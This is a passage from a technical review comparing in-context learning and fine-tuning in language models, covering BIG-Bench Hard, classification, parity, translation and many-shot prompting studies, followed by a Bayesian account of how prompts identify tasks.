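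This is a real weakness, but the comparison isn't quite equal because the prompt included 16 examples in the new wording, while the fine-tuned models had none. Training on several wordings might reduce the drop, but Skianis and Likas didn't try fine-tuning that way. The problem may not arise for a user who controls the prompt and always words it the same way.

Full fine-tuning on one of the six tasks also lowered the model's in-context accuracy on the other five, by 11 points on average, with wide variation. In one run, Skianis and Likas trained the model on French and then on adding seven, and French accuracy fell from 78.3% to 0.8%. Training on both tasks together avoided most of this loss, but across three such pairs it reached 83 to 84% accuracy, compared with 91% for a prompt containing all 32 examples.

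### Up to 150 examples of harder tasks

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, used more examples, larger models and harder tasks. They tested three sizes of Gemma-2, an open model family from Google, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Most of their results come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks that were difficult for the leading models of 2022. In Navigate, for example, the model reads a list of steps and turns and decides whether following them leads back to the start. Most tasks have 250 examples. The researchers kept 100 for testing, which left about 150 to learn from. They gave the models no instructions besides the questions.

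They also tried a combination of the two methods. It trains the weights on prompts that already contain examples, and then puts examples in the prompt again at test time. In the notation used earlier, the prediction comes from

p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x; θ₀ + Δθ)

so the examples affect the answer both as text in the prompt and through the changed weights.

To choose the learning rate and training length without the separate labelled set that Perez, Kiela and Cho had objected to, Bornschein and colleagues used prequential evaluation. It uses every example first as a test and then for training:

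1. Put the examples in a random order and choose one combination of settings.
2. Ask the model to answer the next example, and record whether it is right.
3. Train on the examples seen so far, including the new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no examples remain.

The score for that combination is the share of correct predictions:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ], where ŷᵢ is the answer the model gives with weights θᵢ₋₁

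Here θᵢ₋₁ are the weights after training on the first i − 1 examples, and the term in brackets is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model answers each example before training on it, so memorising can't raise the score. Bornschein and colleagues ran this for 15 combinations of settings per task and kept the model with the highest score. The score is usually lower than the final accuracy because it includes the model's early mistakes, so they measured accuracy separately on the 100 test items.

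| Model | Examples available | In-context learning | Fine-tuning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

*Average test accuracy in per cent over 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, from Bornschein and colleagues. For in-context learning they tried several numbers of examples in the prompt, up to 100, and reported the best.*

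With 30 examples, in-context learning leads by 10 points in the smallest model and 4 in the middle one. In the 27-billion-weight model, the 2-point difference is within the error. With about 150 examples, fine-tuning leads at every size, by 8 to 13 points. The change comes entirely from better fine-tuning results, because the in-context averages stay the same.

With 30 examples, the result depended on the fine-tuning method. LoRA raised the 9-billion-weight model from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above in-context learning. With 150 examples, LoRA and full fine-tuning were nearly equal, at 70.2% and 69.7%.

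The fine-tuning scores might also have been somewhat higher with more training. When Bornschein and colleagues looked for a single combination of settings to use on every task, the best one for fine-tuning had 15 epochs, the most they tried, in all three models.

Some prompted models do gain from more examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a more capable Google model with a much longer context window, went from 72.8% with 30 examples to 76.6% with about 150. That made it 4 points more accurate with prompting alone than the fine-tuned 27-billion-weight Gemma-2.

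### Single tasks from BIG-Bench Hard

For individual tasks, Bornschein and colleagues give numbers for fine-tuning and the combined method but show in-context learning only as curves. The numbers below are prequential scores, so they average over the whole course of learning.

| Task | What it asks | Fine-tuning | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | Work out from someone's day when they were free | 99.7 | 99.2 |
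| Movie Recommendation | Pick the film most like those in a list | 93.3 | 96.2 |
| Hyperbaton | Pick the sentence with its adjectives in the usual order | 90.0 | 94.5 |
| Web of Lies | Decide whether the last person in a chain of claims tells the truth | 67.3 | 91.1 |
| Navigate | Decide whether a walk ends where it began | 65.3 | 84.8 |
| Word Sorting | Put words in alphabetical order | 62.7 | 65.8 |
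| Snarks | Pick the sarcastic one of two statements | 52.1 | 83.1 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | Follow five objects through a series of swaps | 28.9 | 39.3 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | Evaluate a nested sum | 4.0 | 5.1 |

*Prequential accuracy of Gemma-2 27B in per cent on nine of the 23 tasks.*

Fine-tuned accuracy varies as widely as in-context accuracy, from 4% to nearly 100%. Neither kind of training works on Multi-Step Arithmetic, at least when the model has to answer without writing out its working. On Snarks, fine-tuning does about as well as guessing between the two statements, while the combined method gets 83%. The combined method differs mainly in having examples in the prompt, so those examples seem to account for most of its accuracy on Snarks. On Temporal Sequences, the examples add nothing at this model size, and fine-tuning is slightly more accurate than the combined method.

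A model can also score low because its answers are in the wrong format. On Hyperbaton, the fine-tuned 2-billion-weight model averaged 1.4%, although guessing between two sentences would give 50%. The model was almost certainly giving answers that the scoring program couldn't accept. When the prompt also included examples, the fine-tuned model averaged 85.2%. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples has to teach the answer format as well as the task, which could explain part of fine-tuning's 10-point deficit in the smallest model.

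Changing only the labels can also alter the ranking of methods. Bornschein and colleagues made a version of Navigate in which "Yes" and "No" swap meanings. In-context learning did badly on this version, while both kinds of training did much better. With very few examples, every method scored below chance because the model kept giving the ordinary answer. Telling the model that all the answers were flipped made both kinds of training considerably more accurate.

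Adding examples to the prompt sometimes makes no difference. On Sports Understanding, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the 30-billion-weight version of Qwen-3 stayed at about 47% accuracy however many examples it was given. That is no better than guessing, since the questions are yes-or-no.

### Eleven classification tasks

In-context learning and fine-tuning nearly tie on a second set of tasks. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) assembled these eleven tasks in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* to test Google's Flan-PaLM models. Each task asks the model to sort short texts into two or three classes, such as whether or not a tweet contains a complaint. Bornschein and colleagues found that a model with 27 billion weights averaged 82.5% accuracy with in-context learning and 82.6% with fine-tuning. A 9-billion-weight model averaged 82.1% and 81.2%.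 The gap was larger for a 2-billion-weight model, which averaged 74.9% with in-context learning and 77.7% with fine-tuning.

The prompts held at most 20 examples, though, while fine-tuning used all but the last ten of the 50 to 100 available. Each task's accuracy also comes from only 50 held-out answers, so a difference of about 5 points on one task wouldn't mean much.

There are no printed in-context scores for Gemma-2 on individual tasks, but Wei and colleagues report them for the largest Flan-PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. They put four examples of each class in the prompt.

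| Task | Classes | Flan-PaLM 540B, in-context | Gemma-2 27B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a legal sentence overrule an earlier decision? | 2 | 94 | 92.0 |
| Does a tweet contain a complaint? | 2 | 90 | 90.0 |
| Is a sentence subjective or objective? | 2 | 89 | 87.4 |
| Is an institution a university, a company or a research institute? | 3 | 86 | 94.6 |
| Does a sentence report a harmful effect of a drug? | 2 | 84 | 83.2 |
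| Is a contract term potentially unfair? | 2 | 76 | 76.4 |
| Does a tweet contain hate speech? | 2 | 74 | 66.8 |
| Stance of a tweet on abortion | 3 | 69.7 | 70.6 |
| Stance of a tweet on feminism | 3 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| Stance of a tweet on Hillary Clinton | 3 | 60.9 | 64.6 |
| Stance of a tweet on atheism | 3 | 59.6 | 63.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent. The Flan-PaLM column is from Wei and colleagues, without written instructions in the prompt. The Gemma-2 column gives prequential scores from Bornschein and colleagues.*

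The two columns are very similar, with a correlation of about 0.94 across the tasks, even though the models, methods and numbers of examples all differ. So most of the variation in in-context accuracy here seems to arise because some tasks are harder for a language model with either method. Guessing is less successful with three classes than with two, which explains some of the pattern, but the question about institutions has three classes and is among the easiest.

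### Parity and translation

The largest gap in either study is on the 20-digit parity task, which has a simple rule. The model reads a string of zeros and ones and, for each digit, writes "Even" or "Odd" depending on whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. For 1 0 1 1, the answers are Odd, Odd, Even, Odd. A string counts as correct only if all 20 answers are right.

Gemma-2 27B stayed at about 2% accuracy even with 300 examples in its prompt. Bornschein and colleagues found that it got every string right after fine-tuning on about 100 examples, and that the combined method needed only about 30. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model, reached about 20% with 100 examples in its prompt, still far below the fine-tuned Gemma.

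Scoring whole strings makes the gap look larger than scoring each step would. A model that got each of the 20 steps right 82% of the time would complete about 2% of the strings, and at 92% it would complete about 20%. The prompted models may therefore have learned much of the rule without being able to apply it reliably 20 times in a row, possibly because they don't keep an accurate running count with fixed weights. The number of examples is also a little misleading because each contains 20 answers, so 100 strings give fine-tuning 2,000 answers to learn from. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the current digit.

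In translation, prompting had a slight advantage, but only into English. Bornschein and colleagues tested Gemma-2 27B on a set of 1,000 sentence pairs between English and two languages with little text online, Kurdish and Bemba. When the model translated from English, the combined method was marginally better than a prompt alone, and additional examples hardly helped. When it translated into English, both fine-tuning and the combined method did slightly worse than the prompt. They suspect that the model relies on translation skills from pretraining and that training on so few sentences makes its English somewhat less fluent. They didn't test that explanation directly, but it would fit the results for French words in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where training also did worse than the prompt.

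### Training on prompts that contain examples

The combined method was the most accurate, or level with the most accurate, on almost every task in BIG-Bench Hard. With 30 examples, the 9-billion-weight Gemma-2 reached 68.7% this way, more than the 27-billion-weight version reached with either method alone. With three or five examples, the combined method performed about as well as in-context learning, and it improved at least as fast as fine-tuning as more examples were added.

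The gain probably doesn't come mainly from extra training. Each training step does use several answers, because the loss covers every answer in the prompt, and Bornschein and colleagues compare the number of examples in the prompt to a batch size. But on the eight tasks where they varied that number, most of the gain came from adding the first example. Going up to five helped a little more, and beyond that accuracy levelled off or fell. If extra training were the main reason, the gains would probably have continued for longer. It seems more likely that putting examples in the prompt and updating the weights on them each capture information that the other misses, so a tie between the two methods doesn't mean that either has captured everything useful in the examples.

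The choice of examples for these training prompts also matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested the method on translation, database queries and the related task of turning sentences into formal commands, using four open models and eight test sets. When the examples in each training prompt were chosen at random, the trained model gained little from closely related examples at test time. When they closely matched the question, the model became more likely to copy their answers and less accurate on questions without a close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples in training avoided both problems.

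## Results with hundreds or thousands of examples

A prompt with hundreds of examples can hold as much labelled data as many people would use for fine-tuning. It takes more computation to run, because the model has to attend to all the examples for every new question, even if a developer processes a fixed set once and stores the result. On a task with 77 possible answers, a prompt with ten examples leaves out most of the answers, while one with 1,000 probably shows nearly all of them and includes a few examples that closely resemble the question. Accuracy keeps rising well past 100 examples on many classification tasks, but often doesn't on reasoning tasks.

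### How to read a crossover point

An experimenter can find a crossover point by plotting both methods' accuracy against the number of examples and seeing where the curves cross. Suppose in-context learning gets 80% right with 100 examples, 84% with 400 and 85% with 1,600, while fine-tuning gets 65%, 80% and 89%. Fine-tuning is 4 points behind at 400 examples and 4 points ahead at 1,600, so the curves cross between those sizes. Straight lines between the measured points cross at 1,000 examples if the example count is plotted on an ordinary scale and at 800 if it is plotted on a logarithmic one. If each accuracy is uncertain by 2 points, the true crossover could be hundreds of examples away from either estimate.

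The vertical distance between the curves is the gap in accuracy at a given number of examples. The horizontal distance is how many more examples one method needs to reach the same accuracy. In this case, fine-tuning needs 400 examples to reach 80%, four times as many as in-context learning.

Fine-tuning can overtake in-context learning because it keeps improving with more examples or because in-context learning gets worse. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports both. Three examples in the prompt did as well as instruction tuning on 5,000, but with more data the tuned model improved while the prompted one declined. In-context learning is also limited to the examples that fit in the context window. If fine-tuning takes the lead only beyond that limit, its advantage comes from using examples that the prompt could not hold.

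### Thousands of examples in classification

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared the two methods on five classification datasets, with up to 2,000 examples in the prompt. They used Meta's original Llama-2-7B, which has a context window of 4,096 tokens, and two versions that other developers had trained further to handle 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. They also prompted Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They allowed only valid labels as answers and tested on 250 items per dataset.

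| Dataset | What the model classifies | Labels | Random examples | Similar examples | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | The kind of answer a question calls for | 6 | 90.0 | 94.3 | 75 |
| TREC-fine | The same, in finer classes | 50 | 77.2 | 83.9 | 500 |
| NLU | Requests to a home assistant | 68 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 500 |
| Banking-77 | Bank customers' queries | 77 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 750 |
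| Clinic-150 | Requests on many subjects | 151 | 89.3 | 93.8 | 1,000 |

*Best in-context accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama-2 in per cent, from Bertsch and colleagues. The last column gives the smallest number of random examples that reached 95% of the best accuracy.*

Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised this model's accuracy by 37 points on average. Datasets with more labels generally needed more examples before accuracy levelled off. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half the labels from Banking-77 and Clinic-150, the models' accuracy levelled off with fewer examples. On a sixth dataset, where the task is to summarize conversations, the quality of the summaries improved up to at least 250 examples.

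The fine-tuned models were copies of Llama-2-7B with the output layer replaced by one that scores each label. Training changed either all the weights or only a LoRA correction. With small training sets, in-context learning generally beat LoRA. On most datasets LoRA never caught up, even with more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy on most datasets, but only with far more examples than would fit in the prompt. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning with the same number of examples.

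Bertsch and colleagues gave fine-tuning an advantage they acknowledge is unfair, by keeping whichever training epoch scored best on the test items. But they chose the training settings on Banking-77 alone, so those settings may not have suited the other datasets as well. A fine-tuning recipe designed for small training sets might overtake in-context learning with fewer examples. The two methods also didn't start from exactly the same weights, because in-context learning with long prompts required long-context versions of Llama-2. With short prompts, those versions performed about as well as the original.

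Fine-tuning needs many more examples to overtake in-context learning here than it did for Gemma-2 on BIG-Bench Hard, where it was already ahead at about 150 examples. This seems to be mainly because in-context learning keeps improving for hundreds of examples in this study, whereas it stayed flat in the Gemma-2 study.

### Choosing similar examples

A long prompt might help mainly because the model finds a few examples that resemble the question and copies their labels. If so, a short prompt containing only those examples should give nearly the same accuracy.

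Bertsch and colleagues chose examples similar to each test input using BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. With one example in the prompt, choosing the closest instead of a random one raised accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the gain was only 4.9 points, presumably because a random 1,500 already include several close matches. The original Llama-2, which has room for about 100 Banking-77 examples, reached 93.2% with similar examples, compared with 88.1% for the 80,000-token version with random ones.

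The short prompt still depends on a lot of labelled data, because BM25 searched a training set of about 10,000 examples. Comparing that 93.2% with fine-tuning on 100 examples would be unfair.

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, got a similar result on Banking-77 with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 83.4% when the prompt contained the most similar example from each of the 77 classes, and 82.3% when it contained 5,390 random examples, enough to fill the model's 128,000-token window. When they instead used the 70 most similar examples from each class, also 5,390 in total, accuracy fell to 67.4%. They attribute the drop to redundancy among the examples.

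Larger models benefited sooner from random examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter model with small and moderate numbers of examples. As the prompt grew, the smaller model caught up, and the larger one became less accurate at the longest prompt length.

Careful selection may also help fine-tuning. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same sets of 128 examples it had used in prompts. It used prefix-tuning, which learns extra vectors for the model to attend to and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sets that worked well in a prompt tended to work well for training too, especially on open-ended tasks. So selecting examples for one method and drawing them at random for the other will probably bias the comparison.

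### How the examples affect one another

A long prompt could also help because the model processes each example using information from the earlier ones. Attention, the part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of later ones, lets the model use the first 499 examples when it processes the 500th. The model might gradually build a better picture of the task this way. Bertsch and colleagues tested this in several ways.

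Bertsch and colleagues first shuffled the examples. With 1,000 in the prompt, reordering changed less than half as many predictions as it did with ten. Then they grouped the examples by label. This made little difference in short prompts, but with 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 it lowered the accuracy of the 32,000-token Llama-2 by 25.7 points. If the model only looked up similar examples, grouping them shouldn't matter. They think each example needs others with different labels nearby. Alternatively, the model may favour whichever labels come last. Either effect might explain part of the fall that Upasani and colleagues saw, if selecting examples class by class also left them grouped by class.

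In the most direct test, Bertsch and colleagues divided 500 Banking-77 examples into ten blocks of 50 and limited which other blocks each block could attend to. The question could still attend to all 500 examples.

| What each block of examples can attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything before it | 80.0 |
| Only itself | 18.7 |
| Itself and the previous block | 51.2 |
| Itself and the first block of the prompt | 62.2 |
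| Itself, the first block and the previous block | 75.1 |
| Itself, the first block and the two previous blocks | 77.5 |

*Accuracy of the 80,000-token Llama-2 in per cent, from Bertsch and colleagues.*

With the first block and two neighbouring blocks, the model kept 97% of its full accuracy. The first block matters because language models tend to direct much of their attention to the start of the text, whatever it contains, and perform badly when they can't.

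Bertsch and colleagues then kept the block size fixed and added more blocks. When blocks had fewer than about ten examples, adding more blocks lowered accuracy. Once the blocks were large enough, adding more raised accuracy dramatically, although each example still drew on only a few neighbours. They conclude that long prompts help mainly because the question has more relevant examples to attend to.

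The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It suggests that examples don't need to draw directly on distant ones, though information could still pass from block to block through successive layers. But the question attends to all 500 examples, so the model could be combining many of them instead of relying on the closest few. Someone would have to remove the closest examples to find out which it does.

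### Tasks where the closest examples are enough

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, did this for a wide range of tasks. For each prompt they made two shorter versions, one without the 10% of examples most similar to the question and one without the 10% least similar. They call the ratio of the resulting scores the sample learning ratio and average it over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

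SLR = (1/7) Σₗ (score without the least similar tenth / score without the most similar tenth)

If a model scores 80 without the least similar tenth of the examples and 64 without the most similar tenth, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means it makes little difference which tenth is removed.

Classification tasks had high ratios, as did one BIG-Bench Hard task, which involves identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. Mathematics, summarization and most other reasoning tasks had ratios close to 1. Removing similar examples might also remove the correct label from the prompt, so Zou and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same label, and found the same pattern.

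Another experiment kept only the tenth of the examples most similar to the test input. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B did almost as well with that tenth as with the whole prompt. With that tenth removed, both models did clearly worse at every prompt length. At least for classification, this is better evidence for the similar-example explanation than the attention experiment is.

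Zou and colleagues used the ratio to build ManyICLBench, a benchmark with five "similar-sample" tasks and 11 "all-sample" tasks, and ran 12 models on it.

| Model | Similar-sample tasks: 1k | 16k | 64k | 128k | All-sample tasks: 1k | 16k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 31.6 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
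| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-Large (123B) | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

*Average scores out of 100 at four prompt lengths in tokens, for four of the 12 models, from Zou and colleagues.*

As the prompt grows from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, these models gain 29 to 41 points on the similar-sample tasks. On the all-sample tasks, three of the models barely change and Mistral-Large loses 11 points. A high ratio is therefore a good sign that a longer prompt will help. Summarization is a partial exception, since it has a low ratio but improves gradually with more examples.

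"All-sample" is a misleading name, though, because a ratio near 1 could mean either that the model learns from every example or that it hardly uses the examples at all. The flat scores suggest the second explanation for many of these tasks. Another test by Zou and colleagues also supports it, since new examples helped little more than repeated copies of old ones on some of the tasks.

Two models collapsed at 128,000 tokens for a different reason. At that length, Llama-3.1-70B got stuck in repetitive reasoning and made arithmetic mistakes that it hadn't made with shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it on too few texts of that length.

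Zou and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, but their ratio may help predict crossover points. Clinic-150 is one of the classification tasks with high ratios, and fine-tuning on it never beat a prompt with the same number of examples. The parity task is at the other extreme, because knowing the answer for one string of digits doesn't give the answer for a similar string. In the study by Bornschein and colleagues, Gemma-2 27B learned this task only through training.

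### Worked solutions to reasoning problems

For reasoning tasks, examples can include a worked solution as well as the answer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used prompts with up to 128 such examples for mathematics problems and questions about detective stories. They compared ordinary instruction-tuned models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-14B, with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

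The ordinary models gave unstable results and often did worse with more worked solutions. The reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generally improved. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, while writing about a quarter less intermediate text.

When that intermediate text was turned off, Qwen3-14B scored 65.8% with the same 128 solutions. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that models need to reason to benefit from many worked examples. The evidence isn't very strong, because turning off reasoning would probably lower accuracy on geometry even with no examples in the prompt.

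On these tasks, five models did worse on average when the prompt contained the problems most similar to the one being solved than when it contained the least similar ones. The opposite was true on Banking-77. Two geometry problems can use nearly the same words but need different methods, so a model that copies the solution to the closest one may use the wrong method.

On reasoning tasks, the order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew, whereas in classification it mattered less. A reasoning score from a single random order is therefore less reliable with 128 examples than with 16. Chung and colleagues ordered the solutions so that each led smoothly into the next, judging by the model's numerical representations of the problems. With 64 examples, this raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on one mathematics task.

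Even a few examples can produce most of the available gain if the model only needs to learn the answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Upasani and colleagues found that four examples raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 38.8% to 93.7%. Increasing the number to 32 added nothing. Since four examples were enough to reach 94%, the model almost certainly knew the science beforehand.

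### Translation with up to a million tokens

Agarwal and colleagues (2024) did much to start this line of research with *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, in which they gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds of examples or more. As Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, performance improved strongly on many tasks and was comparable to fine-tuning on some, including translation into languages with little text online. But the effect of adding examples differed between tasks, and the longest prompt wasn't always the best.

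More recently, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) compared both methods on one open model, Gemma 3 27B, in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*. They had a pool of 1,012 sentence pairs in English and Efik, a Nigerian language. They either used BM25 to choose examples from the pool for each new sentence, or fine-tuned the model on the pool with LoRA.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
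|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, not fine-tuned | 19.8 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Fine-tuned on 250 pairs | 24.1 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 28.9 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuned on all 1,012 pairs | 27.3 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 30.1 |

*Quality of translation from English into Efik, from Lu and colleagues. The measure, chrF++, runs from 0 to 100 and counts the characters and words shared with a reference translation.*

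Fine-tuning on the whole pool, with no examples in the prompt, scores 27.3. Without fine-tuning, the model does slightly better than that with 25 examples from the same pool in its prompt, and 2 points better with 250. Fine-tuning shows no sign of overtaking prompting up to about 1,000 pairs, although full fine-tuning might have done better than LoRA. Combining the two methods scores highest, but by less than a point over prompting alone. A second Nigerian language, Ibibio, showed the same pattern.

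Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to improve with up to 1,000 random examples. Its average score over ten languages rose from 34.4 with five examples to 41.7. The gain was almost 20 points for Oro, another Nigerian language, but only 2.5 for Mauritian Creole, which the model already translated fairly well. Fifty examples chosen with BM25 did as well as 250 random ones. Translation into English improved much less.

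The source of the examples mattered too. When Lu and colleagues took examples from the Bible and tested on Wikipedia text, scores levelled off or fell as they added more. Fine-tuning on the Bible might have the same problem, but they didn't test it.

Salim and colleagues tested prompts of up to about a million tokens for translation to and from Javanese and Sundanese, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Quality mostly stopped improving between about 16,000 and 65,000 tokens. It fell when prompts extended into the second half of the context window, sometimes below the score with no examples. Instructions and answers written only in the target language helped about as much as at least one of the two kinds of translated pairs they tried, so part of the benefit may come from giving the model more text in the language, even without translations.

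### Stronger models

Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Bertsch and colleagues also tested two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B, on Clinic-150 with 50 to 3,000 examples. Accuracy rose but levelled off early. The number of invalid labels kept falling after that, so the models were partly learning the list of permitted answers from the prompt. In the translation study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 improved more consistently than the open models, which sometimes failed with 500 or 1,000 examples.

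No published study seems to compare prompting and fine-tuning within any of the leading models of 2026. The closest comparison used Gemma 3 27B, which scored 30.1 even after training on all 1,012 pairs and with 250 more in the prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.5 with five examples. Prompting may well have improved more than fine-tuning since these studies, because newer models handle long texts better, but this is a guess.

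### Falling efficiency in long prompts

Accuracy can keep rising while the model uses each new example less and less efficiently. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, measured this by comparing in-context learning with the best possible learner. This comparison requires a task where the best possible answer is known, so they trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) from scratch to predict points on random curves. Each curve was a sum of up to ten pairs of sine and cosine waves, and each example was a point on the curve with noise added.

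The ideal learner for this task is Bayesian model averaging. It considers every possible number of waves, weights each by how well it explains the examples so far, and averages their predictions. Let N(r) be the smallest number of examples with which a learner's average squared error falls to r or lower. The performance ratio is

R(r) = N(r) for in-context learning / N(r) for the ideal learner

This is the horizontal distance between two learning curves, as a ratio. If the ideal learner needs 40 examples to reach a given error and the transformer needs 58, the ratio is 1.45.

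For easy targets, which took about 19 examples on average, the transformers needed at most 10% more examples than the ideal learner. They needed about 20% more for harder targets and 45% more for the hardest. Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformers with simpler statistical methods that choose a single number of waves. In-context learning did better than these methods with few examples but worse with many. For the hardest targets, it failed in about a fifth of the test conditions even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

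Their explanation divides the avoidable error after t examples into two parts:

error(t) = B(t) + E(t)

B(t) is the error that even the ideal learner makes because t examples aren't enough to identify the curve, and it shrinks as t grows. E(t) is the transformer's additional error, which in their experiments stopped shrinking after a few examples. Suppose B(t) is 1/t and E(t) stays at 0.01. To bring the error down to 0.1, the ideal learner needs 10 examples and the transformer needs 12. To bring it down to 0.02, the ideal learner needs 50 and the transformer needs 100. The transformer's error stays above 0.01 however long the prompt is.

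Joo and Klabjan prove a general lower bound on the number of extra examples and call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning. But the proof assumes that E(t) never falls below some fixed level. Their experiments support that assumption for small transformers trained on prompts of 50 examples and tested with up to 100. A model trained better on long prompts might have a much smaller E(t) and so start losing efficiency later.

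The ratio also doesn't compare in-context learning with fine-tuning, which isn't an ideal learner either. In the classification and translation experiments, fine-tuning usually needed more examples than prompting to reach the same accuracy. But if a prompted model has an error that more examples can't remove, fine-tuning could start well behind and still overtake it, as long as further training keeps reducing the fine-tuned model's error.

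## Recognising a known task versus learning a new one

Two examples were nearly enough for Qwen2.5-0.5B to name capitals, but it needed about 16 to double numbers, and Gemma-2 27B failed at 20-digit parity even with 300. One explanation is that in-context learning does well when the model has already learned the task in pretraining. The examples then only have to show which task to do (task recognition). Otherwise the model has to learn a new rule from the examples (task learning), which may be much harder while the weights stay fixed.

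### The Bayesian account

The best-known version of this explanation comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021). A document usually keeps to one kind of content, so a model has to infer what kind of document it is to predict the next word well. In a short biography, for example, a nationality often follows a name. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, the model can infer the pattern in the same way and answer "Polish".

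In a simplified form, the account is

p(y | x, examples) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · w(t)

w(t) ∝ p(t) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, t)

Here t is a possible task and p(t) is its prior, the probability the model assigns to the task before any examples are given. The product measures how well the task fits the examples. The weights w(t) are proportional to prior times fit and add up to 1, so the prediction is a weighted average over all possible tasks. The full version also includes the evidence that the inputs alone provide about the task.

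Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with the labels swapped, so that enthusiastic reviews carry the label "negative". To keep things simple, let the model consider only the normal task and the flipped one. If the flipped task gives each label in the prompt a probability of 0.9 and the normal task gives it 0.1, each example favours the flipped task by 9 to 1. After n examples,

odds of flipped to normal = (prior of flipped / prior of normal) × 9ⁿ

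With a prior of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. Two examples raise them to 81 to 99, just short of even, and a third raises them to 729 to 99.

| Prior of the flipped task | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 8.3 | 45.0 | 88.0 | 99.8 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| One in a million | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 34.7 | 82.7 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

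*Weight of the flipped task in per cent, by number of examples.*

With a prior of 1% and three examples, the model would give the flipped label for a new review a probability of about 80%. That is 0.88 × 0.9 from the flipped task plus 0.12 × 0.1 from the normal one.

Making the prior ten thousand times smaller adds only four to the number of examples needed. Far more are needed when each example is weak evidence. If each one favoured the flipped task by only 1.5 to 1, it would take 12 examples to overcome a prior of 1% and 35 to overcome a prior of one in a million. A task with a prior of zero never gains any weight, however long the prompt is.

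In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) use countries and cities to illustrate how some examples are stronger evidence of the task than others. "Japan → Tokyo" fits both "capital" and "largest city", so it can't distinguish the two tasks, but "Australia → Sydney" rules out "capital". They tested the idea on a task that matches countries with sports. With eight examples, Qwen3-235B got 60% right when the examples used distinctive national sports, and 20% when they fitted several possible rules.

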